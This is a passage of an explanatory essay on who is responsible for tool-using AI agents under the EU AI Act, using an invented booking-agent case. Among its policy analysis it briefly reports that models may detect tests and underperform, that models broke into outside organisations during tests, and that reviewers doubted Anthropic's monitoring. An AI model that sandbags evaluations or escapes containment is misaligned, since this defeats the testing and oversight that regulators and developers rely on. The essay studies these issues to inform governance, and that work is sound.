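# Responsibility for tool-using AI agents, and whether a model can be documented apart from its deployment

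## What a tool-using agent is made of, and who supplies each part

An AI agent is a computer system that takes a series of actions towards a goal with limited human supervision. It is built around a general-purpose model, which is a trained model that can do many different tasks and that companies can build into many products. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are examples. A language model by itself only produces text, but once other software connects it to a browser, a customer database or a payment service, it can reserve a hotel room, rewrite a file or move money. An agent can therefore cause harm directly, whereas a chatbot mostly causes harm through people who act on what they read.

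The parts of an agent often come from different companies. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 30 prominent agents on the market at the end of 2025, nearly all of which ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. Apart from the large AI laboratories and some Chinese developers, the firms selling these agents used another company's model. Nine of the 30 agents let the customer choose among models from several companies.

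There is no settled definition of an agent. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), acknowledges this and instead describes common features, such as some independent planning and action over several steps. The EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, does not define the word either. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and also count as an AI system, so the Act's rules for both models and systems apply. Much of the argument over agents starts from this overlap between model and system.

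### The agent loop

The software around the model is the harness (some papers call it a scaffold). It gives the model instructions, tools, memory and permissions. A tool is an outside program or service that the agent can call. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains how the two work together in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and other agents follow much the same cycle:

1. The harness assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, a description of each available tool and the user's request.
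2. The model processes the prompt and returns either a final answer or a proposed tool call, for example a command that lists the files in a folder.
3. The harness checks the proposal against its permissions. Depending on the settings, it runs the call, blocks it or stops to ask the user.
4. The tool returns a result, and the harness adds that result to the prompt.
5. The harness sends the longer prompt back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model returns a message for the user instead of another tool call.

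One request can trigger hundreds of tool calls. The agent's final message may be a single sentence, but the output that matters is whatever those calls changed.

In this cycle, the model only produces text, and the harness turns some of that text into action. Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, uses this fact to argue that whoever receives an output and is free to refuse it is responsible for accepting it. On that view, the agent's owner is responsible for acting on the model's reply, however bad the reply was. The theory is better at identifying who had the last chance to stop an action than who could have known that it needed stopping, because a harness often has no information except a plausible line of text.

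Some limits in a harness are written instructions in the prompt, which work only as far as the model follows them. Codex's prompt, for example, includes instructions on when to ask the user before running a command. Other limits are enforced in code and hold whatever the model produces. Codex runs commands in a sandbox, which restricts the files and network connections they can reach. But as Bolin points out, the sandbox covers only Codex's own command tool. Tools that the user adds from other suppliers have to enforce their own guardrails, and those suppliers can change the list of available tools during a conversation. The user can also connect the Codex harness to another company's model if that model's service accepts requests in the same format.

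IMDA distinguishes an agent's *action-space* from its *autonomy*. Its action-space is what it can do, which depends on its tools and its permissions on those tools. Its autonomy is how freely it can choose its own steps, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people supervise it. Two agents running on the same model could differ in both. One might have permission to delete bookings but need a person's approval for every deletion, while another might read the database without supervision but be unable to change any records.

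### Sub-agents and connecting standards

Large tasks often involve more than one agent. An orchestrator agent divides the task, assigns the parts to sub-agents and combines the results. This arrangement has a safety advantage because each sub-agent can have its own narrow permissions, whereas a single agent would need access to everything. If one company runs the whole arrangement, it can also inspect all of it. Nugteren argues in *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems* that governance is harder when tasks cross from one company's agent to another's, because no one can see the whole arrangement.

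Two open standards make such connections easier. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects agents to tools. A supplier describes a tool once, in a common format, and any compatible agent can use it. The application that contains the harness opens a separate connection to each supplier's program. According to the MCP documentation, the application handles permissions and consent and keeps the full conversation, while each tool program receives only the context it needs and cannot see into the others. This protects the user's privacy, but a supplier told to cancel booking 5512 cannot check the conversation to see which booking the customer meant.

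Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google released in April 2025, connects agents to one another. A company that offers an agent publishes an "agent card", a small file stating what the agent can do, where to reach it and how to log in. An orchestrator reads the card, sends a task and follows its status, for example "working", "input required", "completed" or "failed". *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains that the design assumes the agent at the other end is opaque. The caller gets a card, a task number and a status, but not the other agent's model, tools, memory or plan.

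A2A Protocol's *A2A and MCP* illustrates the intended division of labour with an imaginary garage, where a mechanic agent uses MCP to run a diagnostic scanner and A2A to ask a parts supplier's agent whether a component is in stock. The scanner has fixed inputs and behaves predictably, whereas the supplier's agent can reason, ask questions and act unexpectedly. But the document also says that a company could offer one of its agent's skills as a tool, so the builder of an orchestrator cannot always tell whether a "tool" relies on another model.

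MCP is the more established of the two. Staufer and colleagues found that 20 of their 30 agents supported it, while six supported A2A, all of them products for businesses. A2A has grown since then. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) reports more than 150 supporting organisations and live use in supply chains and financial services. This is the project's own count of its backers, and it doesn't show how often one company's agent hands work to another's.

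### The parties

The *model provider* develops the general-purpose model and supplies it to others. The *system provider* builds the finished agent, including its harness, and puts it on the market under its own name. The *deployer* is the person or organisation that uses the system under its own authority, such as a bank that installs an agent to answer its customers. The *user* is whoever gives the agent its task, which may be the deployer's employee or a member of the public. *Tool suppliers* provide the tools the agent uses, and *operators of sub-agents* run the other agents it calls on. The *outsider* has no dealings with the agent but may still suffer from what it does.

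One company can fill several of these roles. OpenAI makes both the model and the harness of ChatGPT Agent. HubSpot, which sells business software, runs its Breeze agents on OpenAI's models and leaves much of the configuration to its customers. Staufer and colleagues call an agent like Breeze a joint product of the platform and the business using it, because the platform cannot foresee every use and the business cannot inspect the model.

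What each party knows matters as much as what it does. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes how this knowledge is divided. The model's developer knows how it can fail but not how others will use it. The companies that adapt the model to the setting where harm occurs are often smaller and less technically able. The business that uses it understands its own task best but may not know about weaknesses discovered earlier in the chain. (The paper calls the adapting company the "deployer", but from here on the word has the AI Act's meaning, the organisation that puts the system to use.) Some dangers are unknown to everyone in the chain because they arise only when the parts run together. Philosophers call the general difficulty the problem of many hands.

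### Duties to an authority, debts to a victim

"Who is responsible?" can mean two different things in law. One meaning concerns regulatory duties, which a company owes to a public authority, usually before anything has gone wrong. For example, the AI Act requires model providers to document what their models can and cannot do. It also requires providers of high-risk systems, which the Act regulates most strictly because of their intended use, to manage those systems' risks. A company that ignores such a duty can be fined even if nobody has been harmed. Some regulatory duties begin only after an accident, but the company still owes them to the authority. Nugteren notes that model providers report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission's own supervisor, while providers of high-risk systems report them to national market surveillance authorities.

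Civil liability is an obligation to compensate a victim after harm has occurred. Under negligence, the victim must show that someone failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the loss. Under strict liability, the victim does not have to show carelessness but must still connect the loss to the party being held liable.

A company might file every document the regulator requires and still owe compensation for a careless design. It might also break a paperwork rule and pay a fine to the state, but owe nothing to any private person because the missing document injured no one. So even if the model provider is best placed to carry a regulatory duty, that does not settle whether it should compensate the victim.

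### Documents about models and documents about systems

Model documentation describes a model's design, abilities, test results and limits. Its best-known form is the model card, which developers publish alongside a new model. System documentation describes a finished product, including its tools, permissions, intended use and safeguards. For a booking agent, the model documentation might record how often the model picked the wrong tool in the developer's tests, but only the system documentation could record that the agent is allowed to cancel a reservation without asking anyone.

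Public system documentation for agents is rare. Staufer and colleagues found a public safety report on the agent itself for only four of their 30 products: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. All four come from companies that make their own models, and none of the agents built on another company's model had such a report. Some firms may give their business customers more documentation in private, which this count would not include.

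### A cancelled booking

Booking agents with several suppliers already exist. In May 2026 the travel company Mindtrip launched a service that lets people find and pay for flights inside a chat (Mindtrip, 2026). Mindtrip runs the conversation, the travel-technology company Sabre supplies live flight listings and booking functions, and PayPal handles payment. Mindtrip calls its AI proprietary and names no outside model provider. The invented case that follows adds a separate model provider and a sub-agent.

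A travel firm offers its customers a booking agent. A software company built the agent on a third company's model. The agent can call a payment company's tool and pass hotel and apartment bookings to a sub-agent run by a reservations firm that manages stays for many travel agencies.

A customer named Keller asks the agent to move a stay in Lisbon from June to July. The model proposes a search for June bookings in Lisbon under that name. The harness allows the search, and the reservations firm's sub-agent returns one result, a 4,000-euro apartment that a different Keller booked through another agency. The model then proposes booking a July stay and charging the customer's card. The software company's settings require approval for payments, so the harness prompts the customer, who agrees, and the payment tool takes the money. Next, the model proposes cancelling the June booking. The settings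 require no approval for cancellations, so the harness sends the instruction, and the sub-agent cancels the other Keller's booking and returns the status "completed". The customer reads that the stay has moved to July. The other Keller arrives in Lisbon in June to find other people in the apartment, and the booking terms allow no refund.

| Party | What it chose | What it could see | What it could have changed |
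|---|---|---|---|
| Model company (model provider) | The model's training, tests and documentation | Its own test results, and the text of the exchange if it kept a copy | Training, so that the model more often asks when a name could fit two people |
| Software company (system provider) | The model, the harness, the tools and the rule that only payments need approval | Its own trial runs and the sub-agent's card | The approval rule, or a check that each booking belongs to the customer |
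| Travel firm (deployer) | This agent, and its authority to cancel bookings | A log of instructions and results | The agent's permissions, or a staff check on cancellations |
| Customer (user) | The request, and approval of the payment | The chat window | The request, by adding a booking number |
| Payment company (tool supplier) | The rules for accepting a charge | The amount, the card and the merchant | Very little, since the charge itself was correct |
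| Reservations firm (operator of the sub-agent) | The sub-agent's model and tools, and its rules for cancelling | Every booking and the agency that sold it, but not the customer's chat | Its rules, so that an agency can cancel only what it sold |
| Stranger (outsider) | Nothing about the agent | Nothing until arrival | Nothing |

The reservations firm appears most at fault in this table, because it held the record that would have exposed the mistake. But if the firm had told callers in its agent card to confirm ownership before any cancellation, and the software company's developers never built that step in, much of the blame would move to the software company. The stranger may also have a claim against the agency that sold the apartment, but that agency played no part in the error and would want its money back from one of the others.

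Two questions are in dispute. The first is whether a document about the model alone could have described the risk that this agent would cancel a stranger's booking, or whether that takes a document about the finished system, with its tools and permissions. The second is which of these companies owed a regulator the duty to prevent the cancellation, and which must pay the stranger.

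## The view that a model can be documented on its own

People who favour model-level documentation argue that an agent's most serious risks come from its model, and that the model's developer can test for those risks once on behalf of every product that uses it. They accept that this documentation will never include details specific to one deployment, such as a travel firm's rule on cancellations. The EU has written much of this view into law.

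The practice dates from 2019, when Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. A card would list a model's intended uses, its unsuitable uses, and its test results for different groups of people, such as men and women or people with lighter and darker skin. The paper's two worked examples were a model that detected smiles in photographs and one that scored online comments for toxicity. Each model did a single job, so testing the model was almost the same as testing the product. Developers kept the practice when they moved to general-purpose models, although one such model may now be used in coding tools, call centres and booking agents. Some developers call their versions "system cards", but most of the content still concerns the model.

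### Why test at the source

The simplest argument for documenting a model on its own is cost. Most agents run on a few companies' models, so when Anthropic finds a weakness in Claude, many products share it. Some tests also require resources that most downstream companies lack, meaning companies that build a model into their own products. To learn whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, a tester needs biologists, secure premises and preferably a version of the model that has not been trained to refuse, which developers rarely let anyone else use. A small company that makes software for travel firms has none of these. Regulators can also question a few dozen model providers far more closely than they could question everyone who sells an agent.

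Some faults also have to be corrected where they arose. In the invented Lisbon case, the software company could have added a check on ownership. But the model's tendency to treat the Keller it found as the right one came from training, and only the model company could reduce that tendency for all its customers at once. The same is true of a tendency to follow instructions hidden in a web page or to report a failed task as finished. A downstream company can hardly guard against a tendency it doesn't know about, so the developer has to test for such tendencies and document what it finds.

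A model keeps its dangerous abilities wherever it is deployed, but its safeguards may be missing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a lapse that Anthropic disclosed. The company uses classifiers, which are separate programs that screen a model's conversations, to block help with biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, those classifiers did not run on contractors' traffic. The models still had the same knowledge of biology in those chats. A regulator would therefore have had to test the models to learn what they could do, but those tests would not have revealed that the classifiers were off.

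Another argument for documenting models on their own rests on gaps in the AI Act. When the European Commission was preparing its proposal, it estimated that 85% of systems would fall outside the Act's risk categories and so carry no requirements. A booking agent is unlikely to count as high-risk. Under the Act, its provider must tell customers that they are dealing with an AI but need not document how the agent behaves. Even for high-risk systems, the EU has postponed the main requirements to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type. For now, the model's documentation may be the only technical documentation that the Act requires for an agent. This is a good reason to want it done well, but it does not show that a model is the right thing to document.

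### What every model provider has to write down

The Act treats a model as a component that becomes an AI system only when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. The original proposal sorted systems by intended use, and lawmakers added separate rules for general-purpose models later in the negotiations, as Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt recount in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026). Those rules have applied since August 2025.

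Article 53 requires the provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation ready for the authorities, supply different information to downstream companies, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the content used for training. Open-source providers are exempt from the first two duties if they publish the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and information about its architecture and use. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

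Two annexes set the minimum contents. Annex XI, for the authorities, covers the model's intended tasks, design, training methods and data, and the computing power and energy that went into it. Annex XII, for downstream companies, leaves out most of the material on training. It adds how the model can work with external hardware and software, which matters a good deal for agents.

The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, combines both annexes in a single Model Documentation Form. Tick-boxes beside each field show who is entitled to see it.

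| Heading in the form | For downstream companies | For authorities only |
|---|---|---|
| General information | Names of the provider and model, release dates, any earlier model it derives from | |
| Model properties | General architecture, types and maximum sizes of input and output, a size range | Exact number of parameters, design specifications |
| Distribution and licence | How to obtain the model, and on what terms | |
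| Use | Acceptable use policy, intended uses, suitable kinds of AI system, what integration requires | |
| Training process | | Main stages and methods, reasons for the key design choices |
| Data | Types, origins and curation, in general terms | Quantity, method of selection, checks for unsuitable sources and bias |
| Computing power and energy | | Training time, amount of computation, energy use |

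Downstream companies receive their part of the documentation without having to ask. The provider keeps the authorities' part until the AI Office requests it, and national authorities must make their requests through the AI Office. A downstream company can also request further information it needs to understand the model or meet its own duties. Providers that have signed the Code commit to answering within 14 days except in unusual circumstances.

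The software company in the Lisbon case would learn from this form whether the model company considers its model suitable for agents, how much text the model can take in at once, and what is needed to connect it to other software. The form has no heading for how the model behaves once it has tools, or for how often it acts on the wrong record. Article 53 does require the provider to give downstream companies a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations, subject to trade secrets, so the software company could fairly ask for error rates. But if the model company never measured them, it cannot provide them, and neither annex specifies which errors it should have measured for an ordinary model.

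### Extra duties for the most capable models

The Act sets much stricter requirements for models with systemic risk. It presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less computation, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, using the criteria in Annex XIII. Several of these criteria concern size and reach. For example, the annex presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once its provider has made it available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Point (e) concerns evaluations of the model, including its level of autonomy and the tools it has access to. According to the Commission, such factors can be decisive.

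This is an odd criterion for a rule about models, since a model by itself has no tools. It makes more sense if a developer trains skill with tools into a model and can measure that skill before anyone builds a product on it. On that reading, the provider has some responsibility for tool use.

Article 55 requires these providers to evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Code's Safety and Security chapter sets out a procedure for doing this. The Code is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign it must show in some other way that it complies with Article 55.

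The procedure starts by identifying risks, on two tracks. On one track, the provider searches for itself. It lists the risks to public health, safety, fundamental rights and society that its model could create, studies what would cause each of them and decides which are systemic. On the other track, it must include four specified risks whatever its own search turns up:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm:** the model makes it easier to carry out attacks or cause accidents with such materials.
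- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large or sophisticated attacks on computer systems, including critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model distorts the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

The provider has to consider the model's surroundings as well as its abilities. The Code's list of risk sources includes autonomous operation and long-range planning. It also includes "affordances", the opportunities that a model gets from its surroundings, such as access to tools, the degree of human oversight and interaction with other AI systems. The European Commission cites these entries in its answer on how the Act deals with agents. It also cites a passage on safeguards, where the Code suggests techniques for making populations of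 agents safer, such as identifying the model behind each agent.

Next, the provider evaluates the model for each risk. The Code requires "elicitation", which means bringing out the most that a model can do, so questioning it in a chat window is not enough. The tester may give the model more computing time, better prompts, additional training, a harness and tools. The provider must at least match what a relevant malicious user could achieve, and must also match the conditions of expected use, with equivalent harnesses and tools. To determine those conditions, it considers the products it plans or knows about and how companies already use similar models. Independent outside evaluators must normally take part too.

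Before releasing the model, the provider sends the AI Office a model report. The report describes the model and its expected uses, the evaluations, the safeguards and the provider's reasons for judging the remaining risk acceptable. It must also state the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. The public may see only a summary.

After release, the provider monitors the model through channels such as user feedback, rewards for reporting faults and analysis of usage records. It must update its report if it has reason to think its justification has weakened, for instance because the model has gained new tools or people are using it in a materially different way. For its most capable models, it updates the report at least every six months.

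The resulting document is still about a model, but it also covers much about systems. The provider tests the model with harnesses, predicts what products will be built with it, and monitors those products. The drafters apparently accepted that nobody can assess a model's worst risks in isolation. But their procedure is designed for catastrophes, and a stranger's lost apartment is far below the level of harm that counts as systemic under the Act. The company that built the booking agent therefore could not count on any of these tests to cover its problem.

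### Harnesses that do not exist yet

A developer cannot foresee every harness its model will run in. Customers will connect the model to tools that did not exist when testing ended, and give it permissions the developer would never have recommended. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act rests on the tacit assumptions that models and systems have clear boundaries at deployment and that their risks then stay fairly stable. They consider these assumptions workable for much conventional AI but brittle for agents.

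They illustrate the problem with an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run an office vending machine. The first attempt lost money. Months later Anthropic tried again with better models, better oversight tools and a second AI agent acting as "CEO", and the results in its own offices improved substantially. The same system then ran at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, where it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. The change of setting and customers was enough to change the outcome. Documentation written after the successful trial could have been honest and still misled the newspaper.

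Defenders of model-level testing can reply that a developer does not need to foresee every harness if it tests with a strong enough one. Suppose that experts give a model excellent tools, plenty of computing time and many attempts, and it still cannot carry out a serious cyberattack. A booking agent that uses the same model with fewer tools should not be able to do so either. If A(m, h) stands for what model m can do in harness h, and h\* is the harness used in the test, the claim is that

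A(m, h) ≤ A(m, h\*) for every harness h that people will actually use.

The developer then has to measure only the right-hand side. It does not need a list of future products, and the downstream companies do not need to repeat the test. This reasoning is sensible, and engineers use similar arguments when they test a bridge with a heavier load than it will carry. Whether it works for a model depends on several factors that bridge engineers do not have to consider.

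The harness used in testing has to remain the strongest available, but people keep improving harnesses after a model's release, and experiments have tried to measure how much difference they make. The Code deals with this partly through a safety margin, which keeps a provider some way below the level it considers dangerous, and partly through updates to the model report. If the margin proves too thin, a company that offers its model only through its own servers can restrict a tool, add a filter or withdraw the model. A company that has published its model's weights can do none of this for copies already downloaded, so its margin has to allow for every harness that anyone will ever build.

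The measurement also depends on the model performing at its full ability during tests. Some models can detect when they are being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness, and might then underperform or behave unusually well. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists, among other limitations, the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes. If a model underperforms in testing, the developer measures a value below A(m, h\*), and the model's ability in a customer's harness could exceed the supposed maximum. The Code tells providers to reduce this danger in their evaluations, but it cannot supply a method that is certain to work.

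Other models complicate the comparison further, because an agent and another company's sub-agent may together do something that neither could do alone. To cover this case, the test harness would need access to sub-agents at least as capable as those customers will use.

These difficulties all concern abilities, which generally grow as the harness gets stronger, but mistakes do not follow that rule. The agent in the Lisbon case did not need a powerful harness to cancel the wrong booking, and a better harness would have checked who owned it. The harness most likely to lead to an accident may therefore be a carelessly built one with broad permissions, and a developer that tests only with expert equipment could miss the danger completely. The developer could also test with carelessly built harnesses, but none of them is a worst case that covers all the others.

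The upper-bound argument is therefore reasonable for weapons, cyberattacks and other harms that require great skill, provided that the developer leaves a safety margin, repeats its tests and has reason to believe the model is not underperforming on them. But it gives a downstream company very little assurance about ordinary errors.

### A risk report under review

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, one of a series the company publishes under its own safety policy, helps show how well such a document holds up to critical reading. It covered several models up to 15 July, including an internal model that Anthropic did not plan to release. According to The Next Web, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, as "low", up from "very low" in February.

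Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed that claim for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

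The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they were judging what a document could establish. Anthropic could have vetoed their review but removed nothing from it. They found it most persuasive that the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. That reassurance will no longer hold as models improve, and the reviewers had much less faith in the evidence that would have to replace it.

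The argument in Anthropic's report also depends on more than the models. Its first claims are about hidden abilities and misalignment, but later ones rely on measures that would limit any damage. An appendix describes how the company monitors its staff's use of the models and restricts what the models can access. Customers who run the same model in a different harness are not covered by these internal controls.

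METR reached a similarly mixed judgement on another part of the report, on AI that automates AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR had access to extensive non-public data for this review. The public cannot retrace all of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative from the related *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying that it could help rival developers. A regulator with a right to the full documents is better placed than the public if it uses that right.

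### How the Commission has used its powers

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for model providers since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, who represents model providers, describes a change from the previous year's cooperative supervision. The AI Office now expected providers to have already drafted their documentation. Providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. The AI Office also opened a channel for downstream companies to report problems, which could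 reveal failures that a model provider never saw in its own tests. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, would not tell it which companies had received the requests, but said that they covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

The Commission's tone hardened after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into outside organisations during tests. On 11 September its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, it had not previously raised a recall publicly over specific incidents.

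In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the summary of that report in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office had asked the companies for information after deciding that the documents they had disclosed voluntarily were insufficient. Virkkunen said that the questions concerned security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. The AI Office's first inquiries under the model rules therefore already go beyond the model itself. The reported enforcement so far consists of questions, so it is not yet clear whether the Commission would act on a model report that it found unconvincing.

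The Commission may also struggle to establish that the rules cover these incidents. Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that legal experts question how far the Commission's powers extend when a model escapes from a test. Article 2 of the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but Article 55 requires providers to assess systemic risks that may come from a model's development as well as its use. If the exclusion prevails, a provider's duties could begin only after it has tested its most capable model with the strongest tools.

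## The view that only the deployed system can be documented

Critics of model documentation argue that an agent's risk depends mostly on its tools, its permissions and where it is deployed. A document about the model leaves these out, so someone has to describe the agent as it will run. The EU has adopted part of this view in the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems.

### What the model cannot see

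Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) is an early statement of the argument. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that lures someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email's text may contain nothing malicious, only an urgent deadline and a request to click. The harm lies in the page behind the link, which the model has no access to, so a model could reliably avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. Disinformation raises the same difficulty, because someone can ask a model for accurate news summaries and add misleading context afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, for example in email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses.

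The essay's argument is narrower than its title suggests. It is mostly about misuse, and its authors expect it to apply less strongly to accidents. They also allow exceptions, such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. They had in mind a model that receives only what a user types. An agent with a browser could open the link and look at the page, so it may have the context that their model lacked. But whether it can do so depends on its harness, which rather supports their broader claim.

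Cullen O'Keefe's reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, agrees with many of their points but objects to the blanket statement. Some safeguards work best in the model and others in the system or its surroundings, and deciding where each belongs takes care. This is a fair correction about where to put safeguards. It matters less for documentation, because a company that relies on a safeguard in the model still has to know what the rest of the system does to judge whether that safeguard is enough.

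Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, connects the argument to older ideas in engineering. An international standard defines safety as freedom from intolerable risk, and safety engineers such as Leveson treat it as a property of a whole system, never of one component. Singhal finds that AI developers' own safety frameworks are closer to security. The developer draws a boundary around its model and checks that the model stays inside, but the system around the model may still be unsafe. The invented Lisbon case fits this description. The model proposed a cancellation through a channel it had permission to use, without deceiving anyone or evading any control, and a stranger lost an apartment. However, the argument is conceptual, and Singhal does not estimate how much of an agent's risk comes from outside the model.

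### The trouble with regulating an artefact

Gardhouse and colleagues make a related criticism of the AI Act, whose approach they call artefact-centric because it attaches duties to discrete technical objects. An agent's risks depend on its environment, tools and permissions, all of which can change after the authorities or the provider have classified it. If a business gave its agent access to a payment service, the agent would become more dangerous, but its provider would have no new duties as long as the agent's intended purpose stayed the same.

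This criticism applies to systems as well as models. A system document that a company writes once, at the time of sale, also describes an artefact and can go out of date just as a model card can. Gardhouse and colleagues therefore want regulators to look beyond the artefact to the tools, permissions and interfaces that shape what an agent does, and to use the law that already governs them, such as contract law, tort law and financial regulation. They develop this alternative much less than their criticism and leave its details to future work.

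They also consider recent laws in California and New York, which place heavier duties on large developers rather than on particular models or systems. This avoids some arguments about classification, but it could miss a highly capable agent that a smaller company builds or runs. The software company in the Lisbon case might well be small.

### Listing actions and checking them as they happen

Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) make a more practical proposal in *AI Agents Under EU Law*. They sort agents into nine categories, from customer service to healthcare, and observe that the vast majority share one basic design, a language model that calls tools. But these agents face very different legal requirements. An agent that screens job applications is high-risk under the AI Act, while one that summarises meeting notes is subject only to transparency requirements.

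Because the design reveals so little, Nannini and colleagues want the provider to begin with a complete inventory of the data the agent handles, the other systems it can reach, the actions it can take outside its own software and everyone whose rights those actions could affect. The provider then checks whether each tool processes personal data, interfaces with a connected product, publishes or moderates content on a platform, or operates in a regulated sector. Each of these can make another EU law apply.

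This inventory is meant to show which laws apply, but it could also expose risks before they cause accidents. The software company in the Lisbon case would have had to list the cancellation function and ask whose bookings it could reach. It could reach the booking of every traveller whose stay the reservations firm managed for any agency. The company could have seen that this was too broad without imagining that two customers might be named Keller.

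Nannini and colleagues also argue that limits on an agent belong in code, not in the prompt. An agent that summarises email should have a connection that can read the inbox but has no function for sending or deleting. The provider can then document that the agent is unable to delete mail, which is a much firmer statement than a test score for how often a model obeys instructions.

Philipp Hacker and Matthias Holweg have proposed moving oversight to the orchestration layer, the software that assigns tasks and passes calls between agents and tools. Oversight there can deal with actions as they arise, so it relies less on predictions from tests of the model. Nannini and colleagues describe how such a control might work without stopping the whole task. The software holds a risky action until a person with the right authority decides on it, continues with any steps that don't depend on the decision,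 and then re-evaluates the steps that do. In the Lisbon case, the software could have booked the July stay while someone at the travel firm reviewed the cancellation.

Nannini and colleagues report that the Spanish data protection authority, in guidance from February 2026, adopted a rule of thumb for agents from security engineers. Under this rule, an agent without human oversight should not combine untrusted input, access to sensitive data and the power to take actions that affect people. Whether an agent combines all three depends on its setup, so a regulator could apply the rule from a description of the harness alone. The booking agent arguably breaks the rule, because it reads whatever an outside sub-agent sends back, handles customers' personal and payment details, and cancels stays without asking anyone.

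Control at the orchestration layer covers only what passes through that layer. The software company can inspect the instruction it sends to the reservations firm's sub-agent, but not what happens next. Nannini and colleagues also cite research on coordinated attacks in which each agent's part looks harmless by itself. If every company supervised only its own agents, no one could recognise such an attack.

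### How the Act decides which systems matter

The AI Act's main requirements for systems apply only to high-risk ones. A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that already needs an outside assessment under the EU laws listed in Annex I, as many medical devices do. It can also be high-risk because its intended use falls within one of the eight areas in Annex III, which include employment, education and law enforcement. Neither test depends on what tools the agent has or whether a person approves its actions.

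So much depends on the intended purpose, which the Act defines as "the use for which that system is intended by the provider". The evidence for it is the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. A company could be tempted to sell an agent that will do almost any office task, add a line to its terms of service forbidding use in recruitment, and argue that the strict rules do not apply.

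The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, would make that harder. If a provider presents a general-purpose system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission considers those uses part of the system's intended purpose, particularly where its capabilities make them feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Any limits must be clear, concrete and consistent across all of the provider's materials, and a disclaimer is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote the use it forbids. The law firm Arthur Cox points out that human involvement does not affect classification under the draft. Nannini and colleagues advise providers that want to stay outside the high-risk category to block the excluded uses in the software as well as in the contract.

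Even the final guidelines will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Secure Privacy, a compliance company, reports that the Commission extended its consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of 2026. The Commission does not appear to have published one by early December.

Even with good guidelines, sorting agents by purpose gives odd results. A general office assistant could need a full technical file because its provider advertised it too broadly, even if nobody ever uses it for recruitment. The booking agent can spend customers' money and cancel other people's holidays but needs no such file, because travel is not on the list. Other product laws do not obviously fill this gap. According to Nannini and colleagues, the EU's General Product Safety Regulation probably does not cover software sold without a physical product,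 and the Cyber Resilience Act deals with cybersecurity. They conclude that no EU law requires providers to show in advance that an ordinary agent will not harm people in normal operation.

### What goes into the technical file

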